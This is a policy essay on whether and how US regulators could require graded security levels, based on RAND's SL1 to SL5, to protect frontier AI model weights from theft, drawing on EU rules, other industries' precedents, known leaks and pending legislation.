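RAND gave regulators some grounds for this worry in 2024. It described each benchmark as an estimate of the minimum measures for a level and expected to correct its lists of measures over time. It intended the lists to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. It called judging which real systems meet the requirements "a challenging and even controversial task". RAND also describes its 2026 levels for research know-how as "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

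The experts RAND consulted agreed less about the higher security levels. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted slightly more security, some slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. For SL4 and SL5, they disagreed about what was possible. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, which would make the higher levels a waste of money. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, which would make an SL5 certificate nearly worthless.

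Even when the experts agreed on a list, they disagreed about which items contributed most to security. They argued heatedly about capping how much data can leave a machine that holds the weights. Some thought the cap would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought it would do little good and badly disrupt legitimate work. A regulator who wanted to shorten the list to save companies money would have trouble deciding what to cut.

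### Testing against an attacker

Each RAND level is meant to stop a class of attacker, so a regulator could test a system by hiring people to imitate that attacker. Suppose the regulator requires the system to stop more than half of such attacks, and the testers fail five times in a row. If the system stopped only half of such attacks, five straight failures would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. Passing would be fairly good evidence that the system meets the requirement, as long as the tests were independent and as strong as the real attacks.

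The table shows what five tests would cost if each used the full budget in RAND's definition of the attacker.

| Level | Did RAND's experts agree on the measures? | Budget for one attack | Cost of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Largely | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| SL2 | Largely | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| SL3 | Except on details | $1 million | $5 million |
| SL4 | No | $10 million | $50 million |
| SL5 | No | $1 billion | $5 billion |

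Five tests at SL3 would cost half a percent of a $1 billion research budget. The largest developers could also afford five at SL4, but those tests would need 500 people for a year. Five at SL5 would take 5,000 people several years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

At the top levels, a testing firm's budget is a smaller problem than what it lacks at the start. A commercial firm with $10 million could not do what a foreign intelligence service does with the same amount, because the service has already paid for tools and access. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to find or buy. A state that used the flaw in 50 operations would pay $10,000 per operation, while a testing firm might have to pay the full price for a single test.

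The testers also don't know all the methods they are supposed to imitate. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. States have sometimes used new kinds of attack for years or decades before anyone else discovered them. If testers fail to steal the weights with publicly known methods, the regulator still doesn't know whether the system would resist methods that states have kept secret.

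A developer that has never detected a theft may have excellent security. But its weights may already have been stolen, since most intrusions by sophisticated groups last for years before the victim notices.

RAND's lists have the same lack of evidence, because they rest partly on experts' feasibility scores. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the 38 attack methods, and RAND's researchers took a rough center of their opinions. The experts disagreed much more about what states could do than about what criminals could do, especially with methods such as reading a computer's faint electromagnetic signals. RAND's approach was probably the best anyone could do with public information, but a company could use the disagreement to challenge an SL4 rule in court.

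### What an inspector can check instead

An inspector who can't test the promise can still check whether the company has taken particular measures. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the requirements in NIST's SP 800-171 and, as a future step, the highest level of the Pentagon's certification program for contractors. The benchmarks for SL1 to SL4 also follow the four stages of CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model. "Zero trust" means checking every user and device each time they request access, even those already inside the company's network. SL2 requires the "Initial" stage and SL3 requires "Advanced". An inspector could therefore use existing federal documents for much of the work.

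A company can pass nearly every item on such a list and still have weights that are easy to steal. RAND points out that strong security against one kind of attack doesn't compensate for weak security against another. If an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can take that copy despite the guards and encryption around the official one. An inspector could correctly report that the company passed 98 percent of the items, but that score would be a very poor measure of its security.

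A list also gets out of date. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes confidential computing, which protects data from the rest of the machine while a chip processes it. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for everyday use with model weights. RAND therefore added "when available" to the item, which means an inspector would have to decide every year whether it was available.

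Attackers also become more capable over time. RAND's definitions include an attacker's people, time and money, and AI tools let a small team do more with all three. Measures that stopped a $10,000 attack in 2024 might not stop one in 2026. If a rule required companies to stop a $10,000 attack, they would have to strengthen their security as attackers improved, but nobody could easily check whether they had complied. An inspector could easily check for the 2024 measures if the rule required those instead, but they would protect less each year.

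This difficulty helps explain why general cybersecurity frameworks have moved away from fixed levels. RAND notes that frameworks such as NIST's now tend to let each organization set its own requirements. That works reasonably well when an organization bears most of the loss from a breach, but it lets frontier developers reach very different conclusions about what is secure.

### The SL5 standard of 2026

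The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* shows how much work it takes to turn one level into checkable requirements. It contains 43 controls in ten families, nearly all from NIST's SP 800-53. Many of NIST's controls have blanks for an organization to fill in. The draft reprints each control, fills in some of the blanks and adds its own guidance, so a security team that knows SP 800-53 can see what is new.

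One NIST control, for example, requires an organization to install small entry chambers with two interlocking doors but lets it choose the locations. The draft requires them at every entrance and exit of a "Red Zone", the physically hardened area that houses all systems with network access to the protected information. An inspector can check this by walking around the building. The draft also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every connection between sites, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Racks holding the most sensitive equipment need shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, and a technician can measure the reduction.

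The draft begins with buildings, hardware and staff because they take the longest to arrange. A company can't easily add continuous shielding to a finished data center, and chip designers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. The drafters want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029 and think this requires starting immediately. Fourteen of the 43 controls deal with buying equipment and managing suppliers, and the rules for vetting staff depend heavily on a separate document.

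The draft leaves most of SL5 for later versions. The complete standard is meant to build on IL6, a Pentagon security standard for cloud services that handle classified information. IL6 includes the FedRAMP High requirements. The draft also leaves open some of the hardest questions in the areas it does cover.

The draft's main defense against theft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the isolated network that holds the weights. But that limit isn't settled yet, and each company decides how often to test whether data can get out. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft with very different limits and testing schedules.

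They also require each isolated network to stay within one building, with no direct network link to another. Large transfers between buildings have to travel on encrypted physical media. This would make it hard to train one model across several data centers, which the draft lists as an important unsolved problem.

Other problems need research. For example, poisoned training data could carry a hidden attack into the secure area, and the drafters admit that the best available detection methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They are also unsure whether suitable chips will be available in time. An official could not fairly punish a company in 2026 for lacking chips that are not on sale.

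The draft doesn't solve the verification problem either. The company's chief security officer or site security manager would certify that a building meets the standard used for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The drafters ask whether this would give meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification probably wouldn't satisfy a regulator, because the signer would work for the company seeking the certificate.

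### A national effort to reach SL5

The team that developed RAND's levels has proposed that the government solve many of these problems itself. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), they call for a two-to-three-year "national AI security sprint." The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the work across the Pentagon, the Commerce and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and others. The aim is to have the tools for SL5 ready if they become necessary, without yet requiring anyone to use them.

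The proposal assigns several unsolved problems to federal agencies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would look for ways to prove mathematically that the software running frontier models behaves as intended, and to rewrite insecure software without breaking it. DARPA and the National Science Foundation would also support research on chips that resist physical tampering, leak less information through their timing, and can prove what code they are running. The chip research should reach at least the fifth step on the government's nine-step scale of technical readiness, roughly when engineers test components in realistic conditions.

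According to the essay, no existing facility could make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The government would begin with a feasibility study, then build small prototypes that run finished models but don't train new ones, and only then build full-scale facilities, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own these facilities and run them with private partners, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

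A rule requiring private developers to meet SL5 now would skip the feasibility study and the prototype. This is a strong technical reason not to impose one yet. It's also a reason for the government to begin the research because, according to the essay, competition discourages any single company from paying for it.

The proposal would also have the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' login details. These agencies know many of the methods that the best attackers use, so withstanding their attacks would be much stronger evidence of a company's security than passing any test a commercial firm could offer.

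The evidence would still be incomplete. A quarterly exercise would be much shorter than the year-long operation that SL4 has to withstand. The agencies might also hold back their best tools, because using a secret flaw in a test risks exposing it. They also can't imitate a foreign method they have never seen. Government testing could make SL4 much easier to judge, but an SL5 certificate would probably always require considerable trust.

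### Europe's attempt to write an attacker into a rule

The European Union has already tried to require protection against particular attackers. Its AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that the European Commission released the third draft on March 11, 2025. datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)* lists a concrete security target among that draft's changes, with companies required to take measures that at least met RAND SL3.

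The drafters, whose working-group chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, removed that minimum before the final version in July. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) instead requires each company that signs to write a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, and it must account for the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

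The attackers that signatories must plan to stop are much like RAND's OC3, the criminal syndicates and insiders that SL3 has to stop. But the code doesn't specify their budget, staff or skill level. Suppose the hypothetical company from the first section sold its model in Europe and signed the code. The March draft would have required it to meet SL3, but under the final text it could write that it intended to stop outside criminals and dishonest employees, without specifying whether the criminals were one professional with $10,000 or ten with $1 million. It would also decide for itself whether to expect a foreign intelligence service.

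The code then refers to a list of security measures. A company may replace a measure that doesn't suit its systems if the alternative achieves the same objective, which makes the list less likely to keep companies using old methods. The company must explain to the EU's AI Office how its measures meet the goal, including how closely they follow relevant standards or guidance. The code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance. The company must also provide any available reports from outside security reviewers.

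The duty doesn't apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. As published models improve, the duty covers only the closed models that remain ahead of them. Biden's AI diffusion rule had a similar exemption.

The European case gives the technical explanation only partial support. The drafters thought SL3 was clear enough to propose as a legal benchmark less than a year after RAND published its final report. They then dropped the fixed level, perhaps because they doubted that anyone could check it or because companies wanted more freedom. But they kept the requirement to name attackers, so uncertainty about the levels did not stop them from basing a rule on who might steal the weights. The AI Office has to judge whether a company's explanation is convincing, which is easier than proving that the company's system would stop a given attacker.

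### A rule at SL2 or SL3

Supporters of a rule can reply that it could start with the lower levels. Most of the problems described here are much worse at SL4 and SL5 than at SL2 and SL3. Experts mostly agree on what criminals and amateurs can do, and companies already pay testing firms to imitate them. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and tests that start from an insider's position. These advantages partly make up for the months a real syndicate could spend studying the company.

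Other standards show that an attacker-based level can be turned into a list of requirements. RAND cites ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, as a framework that prioritizes concreteness. It defines four security levels by an attacker's methods, skills and resources, and lists technical requirements for each. The federal standard FIPS 140-3 grades encryption devices on a four-level scale, and laboratories test products against it. This shows that the government can write and maintain graded security standards, though an encryption device is far simpler than an AI company.

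*From Principles to Rules* (2024) cautiously argues that regulators and standards bodies may be able to specify AI security requirements effectively by drawing on the national security community. This seems most plausible where officials have long experience, such as in protecting buildings and vetting staff. They have less experience with attacks specific to AI. Experts told RAND they were very uncertain how feasible it was to copy a model through its public service, which criminals as well as states might try. Even an SL3 rule would therefore need regular revision.

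SL2 would be the easiest level to require, but it would leave a dishonest engineer plenty of opportunities to steal the weights. SL3 would be harder to check but much more useful. A regulator could require SL2 immediately and SL3 after a year or two, and use the time in between to settle the details experts disagree on.

Standards may also mature because a rule requires them. Chipmakers have little reason to design expensive security features until customers insist on them, and testing firms won't train many AI specialists before companies have to hire them. The Pentagon's certification program partly supports this view. Congress provided for it before its details were settled, and RAND could later include its highest level in the SL3 benchmark. But one example can't show that standards usually develop this way. A premature rule could also make companies spend heavily on measures that turn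 out not to work.

A regulator can limit that danger by specifying in the rule which kind of attacker companies must defend against and leaving the list of measures to a technical body such as NIST, which could revise it every year. Companies could propose substitute measures, as they can in Europe. Such a rule wouldn't prove that any system was secure, but it would let a regulator act against a company that kept its weights on an unencrypted laptop, because that would fail any reasonable version of SL2.

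The immaturity of the levels is therefore a good reason not to make SL5 mandatory and a fair reason to hesitate over SL4. It explains much less well why there is no voluntary guidance, since a mistake there would do little harm and companies' experience would help NIST improve the next version. Federal priorities don't fit the explanation well either. The AI Action Plan and Section 1513 both focus on the strongest protection, whereas officials waiting for answers to the technical questions would more naturally have started with SL2, where the experts already agreed.

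## What has brought graded security rules elsewhere, and what could bring them here

The federal government has written graded security rules for chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear plants and defense contractors without waiting for experts to agree on every detail. The histories of those rules give some idea of what it takes to get them and what might lead to security levels for model weights.

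### Four industries with security levels

| Industry | What prompted the rules | Main statute | Levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | The attacks of September 11, 2001 | A 2006 appropriations act, replaced in 2014 | Four tiers, by risk | Authority lapsed in July 2023 |
| Power grid | The blackout of August 2003 | Energy Policy Act of 2005 | Low, medium and high, by impact | In force, with fines |
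| Nuclear plants | The attacks of 2001, which led to a revision | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | One defined attacker for power reactors, another for sites with bomb-grade material | In force, with mock attacks |
| Defense contractors | Foreign hackers' thefts of weapons data | Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 | Three certification levels | In new contracts since November 2025 |

After the 2001 attacks, officials feared that terrorists would blow up a chemical plant or steal its chemicals, but Congress took five years to pass a law. Plants that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report to the Department of Homeland Security, which put the riskiest ones into four tiers. All four tiers had to meet the same 18 standards, but plants in higher tiers had to do more to meet them. Congress didn't let the department reject a security plan just because it lacked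 a particular measure, so each plant could choose its own fences and alarms. In July 2023 the House voted to extend the law, but one senator objected and the Senate did not act before it expired.

The 2003 blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Overgrown trees and faulty software caused it, not an attacker, but Congress responded by making the industry's reliability standards mandatory and including cybersecurity in them. The first cybersecurity standards, approved in 2008, let utilities decide which of their assets were critical, and many reported that they had none. In 2013, regulators approved fixed criteria for rating assets as low, medium or high impact. A power plant that can produce at least 1,500 megawatts, for example, generally rates as medium. The rating depends on how much a failure would disrupt the grid, regardless of who might cause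 it.

Since the 1970s, nuclear plants have had to defend against a specific kind of attacker, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls the design basis threat. This attacker is a well-trained, armed group whose members are willing to die and may have help from an insider. The commission described a stronger attacker in 2003 and added cyberattacks in 2007. It keeps the exact number of attackers and their weapons secret. At least once every three years, a mock force attacks each power plant to test whether the guards can stop it.

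The Pentagon's security rules for contractors began as a response to thefts of information, which makes them the closest parallel to rules for model weights. In 2018 Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes of data, more than half the size of the hypothetical company's weights, on undersea warfare from a Navy contractor. At the time, contractors mostly vouched for their own security. The Pentagon announced five certification levels in 2020 and reduced them to three the next year, after companies complained about the cost. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, Level 2 has the 110 in NIST's SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds 24 more to protect against "advanced persistent threats", which mostly means hackers working for states.

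### What the cases have in common

In all four industries, something went badly wrong in public before the government wrote or strengthened the rules. The failure had to be visible, though it could happen in another industry or without an attacker, and officials needed legal authority to respond. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had that authority, so it strengthened its rules 19 months after September 11. Chemical plants got their first federal rules after five and a half years, and the grid got its three levels after ten. If a theft of weights became public in early 2027 and Congress had to start with a new law, graded levels would arrive in 2037 at the grid's pace.

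The government acted in all of these cases, so they can't show how often a visible failure leads to rules. Water utilities are a counterexample, since the EPA did not revive its cybersecurity memorandum after hackers broke into the Pennsylvania water authority in 2023.

Only the nuclear rules are based entirely on the kind of attacker a facility must withstand. Level 3 for defense contractors was designed with an attacker in mind, but the sensitivity of the information decides which contractors need it, and they pass by meeting a list of requirements. The commission doesn't require a nuclear power plant to defend against an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because it regards that as the government's job. A rule at SL4 or SL5 would therefore require more of an AI developer, in this respect, than the government requires of a nuclear power plant. SL3 is closer to the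 nuclear rules, since it doesn't cover attacks by states either.

### Known thefts and attempts

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, and the two best-known leaks were not typical thefts. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a version of one of Mistral's models. After the LLaMA leak, two senators wrote to Meta asking how it had happened, and a few weeks later Meta published the weights of the next version itself. The letter was the only response from Congress, but Meta had been willing to share the model fairly widely, and nobody could point to serious harm.

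The best-documented theft of AI secrets was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024), he copied company files into Apple's Notes app, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A Chinese company was secretly paying him $14,800 a month at the time. Another employee allegedly swiped Ding's badge at Google's headquarters while Ding was in China, so that he would appear to be at work. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

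Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets* reports that prosecutors charged him with taking more than 500 files about the supercomputing data centers Google uses to train and run large models. The files contained plans and know-how, not weights. Pasting material into a notes app, as he did, would not have worked for a terabyte of weights. A cap on data leaving the machine that holds the weights would not have stopped him, because the files were small and stored elsewhere.

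In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, and accused him of bugging an executive conference room. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that a team that searches for surveillance equipment found the device on September 30. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The room had no security camera until OpenAI added one, which the FBI says recorded the engineer checking behind the television.

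OpenAI said it had no indication that the former employee had taken weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations but didn't explain in their complaint why he wanted the recordings. His lawyer says he will fight the charges, according to Entrepreneur's *A Former OpenAI Employee Was Arrested for Bugging a Company Conference Room*. If the accusation is true, the case supports RAND's view that companies have to worry about spying through people as well as hacking. It also shows the value of checking for such devices, since OpenAI believes it found this one within days.

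Both engineers' cases led to prosecutions. The attorney general called the bugging a serious threat to national security, but the arrest doesn't seem to have produced any new requirement for AI companies. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has written to the companies about security, but they can ignore a letter from one member of Congress. A committee can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will run the committees from January 2027.

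### Why a theft might never become public

A theft can prompt a rule only if people find out about it. Prosecutors dated Ding's first uploads to May 2022, about 19 months before Google discovered what he was doing. He was one man using office software, and a foreign intelligence service would probably hide a theft much better.

A company that does discover a theft may keep it quiet. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual and no customer data was involved. That decision may have been reasonable, but it kept officials from learning anything from the breach for more than a year.

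The law closes only part of this gap. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq in November 2026, so its investors should hear about a serious theft. But the company decides what is material, and the attorney general can delay disclosure on national security grounds. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but as enacted it counts a theft of weights only if the theft causes death or injury.

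American spies might also discover a theft by seeing a stolen model in use abroad, but they would have a good reason not to announce it, since doing so could reveal how they knew. If a foreign company openly released a model that resembled an American one, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had stolen the weights or trained an imitation on the American model's answers.

Suppose companies notice half of all thefts, half of those become public, and investigators can prove in half of the public cases that the thief took weights. Then only one theft in eight would be clear enough to prompt a rule. The real fractions are unknown, so the small number of public cases is weak evidence of how many thefts have occurred.

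In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Wiblin thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights. Wiblin offers no direct evidence, but the claim is hard to dismiss because such thefts could easily leave no public trace.

### A public theft

A proven theft by a foreign state would probably lead to some kind of rule fastest. Within three weeks after criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents, and in July it required them to add protections. It could act quickly because it already had authority over pipelines. No agency has similar authority over how AI developers store their weights.

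The government would therefore use the tools it already has, and the resulting rule might not contain levels. If the thief were a foreign employee, officials might revive the idea of barring foreign staff from frontier models. If state hackers had broken in from outside, Congress might order companies to improve their security, but a hurried bill would probably require only "strong" or "reasonable" protection. Officials would be more likely to use graded levels if NIST had already published some, because they could require SL3 or SL4 in a single sentence.

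The clearest warnings would be an indictment that mentions weights, a securities filing about a breach at a developer, or a company stopping work to improve its security. The last has already happened. On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The delay will last longer if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety or security by January.

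Amodei said no actual or suspected incident had caused the delay. Even so, the delay suggests that a leading developer doesn't consider its current security good enough for its next model, which is useful evidence for anyone who wants a rule. In the same essay, he called for strong security for weights and algorithmic secrets. But The National lists five elements he wants in a federal law, and weight security isn't one of them. They cover assessing, testing and auditing models and slowing their development.

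### Extending Section 1513

Graded security could also spread from the Pentagon's purchasing rules. Section 1513 already requires graded protection for the AI that the department acquires, so officials will have to define each tier. Other agencies could then copy those tiers. The government could add them to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs purchases by nearly all agencies, or Congress could broaden Section 1513 in a later defense act.

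Companies would probably accept security tiers in federal contracts more easily than new regulations, because they could still turn down the contracts. The tiers would also help developers with no federal contracts, since insurers and large customers could start asking developers to meet them. But the tiers would not bind the hypothetical company.

Defense contractors' experience suggests that graded rules for model weights would take a long time. Those contractors had to meet SP 800-171 by the end of 2017, and the government didn't propose similar requirements for contractors across the civilian agencies until January 2025. An early sign of progress would be a draft purchasing rule under Section 1513 that defines the tiers. It would matter a great deal whether the draft named attackers for each tier or only ranked the possible damage.

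The year-end defense bill is another possible route. Lau and colleagues report a push to include stricter export controls on chips in it, and Congress could add a clause on weights in the same way. Wiblin points out that presidents find it hard to veto bills that fund the military or keep the government open. Trump vetoed a defense authorization act in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days.

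### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

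President Trump has suggested that he would use the veto. In September he said existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). A strict general law on AI is therefore unlikely to pass before January 2029 unless he changes his mind. A narrow law on protecting weights might do better. Wiblin argues that nobody in Congress likes the idea of China stealing American models, and that a law could make companies fix their security before they train more powerful ones. S. 5601, the bill on reporting by Pentagon suppliers, has both Republican and Democratic sponsors, which is some evidence that the two parties share this concern. Trump also often talks about staying ahead of China, so vetoing a bill to protect weights would be awkward for him.

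So far, the main bills are about what models can do. The most prominent Senate effort came from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September, people involved told Semafor that it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. According to Reuters, the negotiators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. By late November, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, Cruz was hoping for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

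A duty of care could eventually lead to graded security levels, because someone has to decide what counts as reasonable care. If a thief took the hypothetical company's weights from its laptop, a court would have to decide what a careful developer would have done. The court could use published levels to answer that question. Without them, each side would hire its own experts.

Several House bills touch on model storage. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, would require independent audits and includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model in its definition of catastrophic risk, so an auditor might look at how a company stores its weights. But the definition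 covers only harms that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it doesn't specify which attackers the company should be able to stop.

Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would review whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. The NSA knows more than almost anyone about how foreign states steal data, so it would make sense for it to examine how the company stores the model's weights too. An amendment requiring this would be a good sign that Congress was moving toward weight security.

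### Senator Cantwell's principles

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee and its likely next chair, set out six principles for AI legislation in October 2026: enforceable federal standards; continuous testing and auditing; transparency and accountability; partnerships between government and industry; protection for children, workers and people affected by important AI decisions; and international cooperation. She proposes that NIST write measurable, risk-based standards, and that developers not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets them (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

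Her standards would require "proportionate safeguards", with closer oversight of models that show dangerous capabilities. That could easily become a scheme that grades models by how dangerous they are. Her list of catastrophic risks includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI agents that escape from secure tests, but not stolen weights. The audit would come before release, so a developer that kept its best model for internal use might not need one.

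Cantwell has not yet written a bill. An aide told Roll Call that penalties would depend on later negotiations (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Earlier in the year she co-sponsored a Republican's bill that would write NIST's AI center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. That bill would be easier to pass, and the center could add voluntary security levels for weights.

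### A proposal for hazard levels

The closest thing to a general graded scheme is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy document from November 2026 with no named author. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check that each model's safeguards matched its risk and protected it from theft and misuse.

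These levels rank models by how dangerous they are, not by the attackers they must be protected against. They were inspired by the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, which are also mainly about danger. Biosafety levels are meant to keep germs from infecting staff or escaping by accident, and don't specify how skilled a thief a laboratory should be able to stop. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress passed a separate law on who could possess dangerous germs and how laboratories had to secure them. The government also has separate rules against the theft of nuclear material, which do define an attacker.

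The same could work for AI. The hazard level would determine how much protection a model needs, and RAND's levels would define what that protection has to achieve. Officials might put the hypothetical company's model in a middle hazard level because it can break into ordinary corporate networks, and require SL3 for everything in that level. If intelligence agencies learned that a foreign state was trying to steal the weights, officials could raise the requirement to SL4 without changing the hazard level. The document doesn't propose this second step, but its examiners would need something like it to decide whether a safeguard was strong enough against thieves.

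Six months is very ambitious. RAND has already done much of the work on security, but agencies would have to agree on when a model becomes dangerous, and experts have no settled way to measure loss of control. The power grid's rules took about five years to go from the first mandatory cybersecurity standards to three fixed levels. A rough first version that NIST revised every year would be more realistic.

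### State laws

States may require developers to protect their model weights before Congress does. Illinois adopted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. From January 1, 2027, the large frontier developers it covers must protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

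Nee, a lawyer, describes the Illinois requirement as a duty to adopt cybersecurity safeguards and mentions no security levels. California's 2025 law is lighter, requiring large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow their own plan.

State laws could still lead to federal security levels. A developer has one set of original weights, so any protection Illinois requires for them would apply nationwide. If Illinois took a company to court, the two sides would argue about how much protection was enough, and the company might then prefer a clear federal standard. An enforcement case, or state guidance that refers to RAND's levels, would be an early sign.

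California may go further. In November 2026, a panel of experts appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set its own safety and security standards, with reference to national and international ones, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Since there are no federal security levels to refer to, California might borrow from the European code, which requires companies to specify which attackers they intend to stop.

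Congress could also cut this process short by overriding state laws. The Senate negotiators discussed blocking states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks, and Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework has to replace state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and 19 other organizations instead asked the Senate in a letter for binding federal standards as a minimum, with states free to add to them.

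A single federal standard at SL3 would be better for weight security than 50 vague state duties, but it matters more whether that standard is ready before Congress overrides the state laws. Khan warns that Congress could override them quickly, while federal agencies would need years to develop the methods that are supposed to replace them. If a federal law overrode the Illinois duty in 2027 and NIST published its levels in 2030, developers would go three years without a legal duty to protect their weights, unless the federal law included a temporary one.
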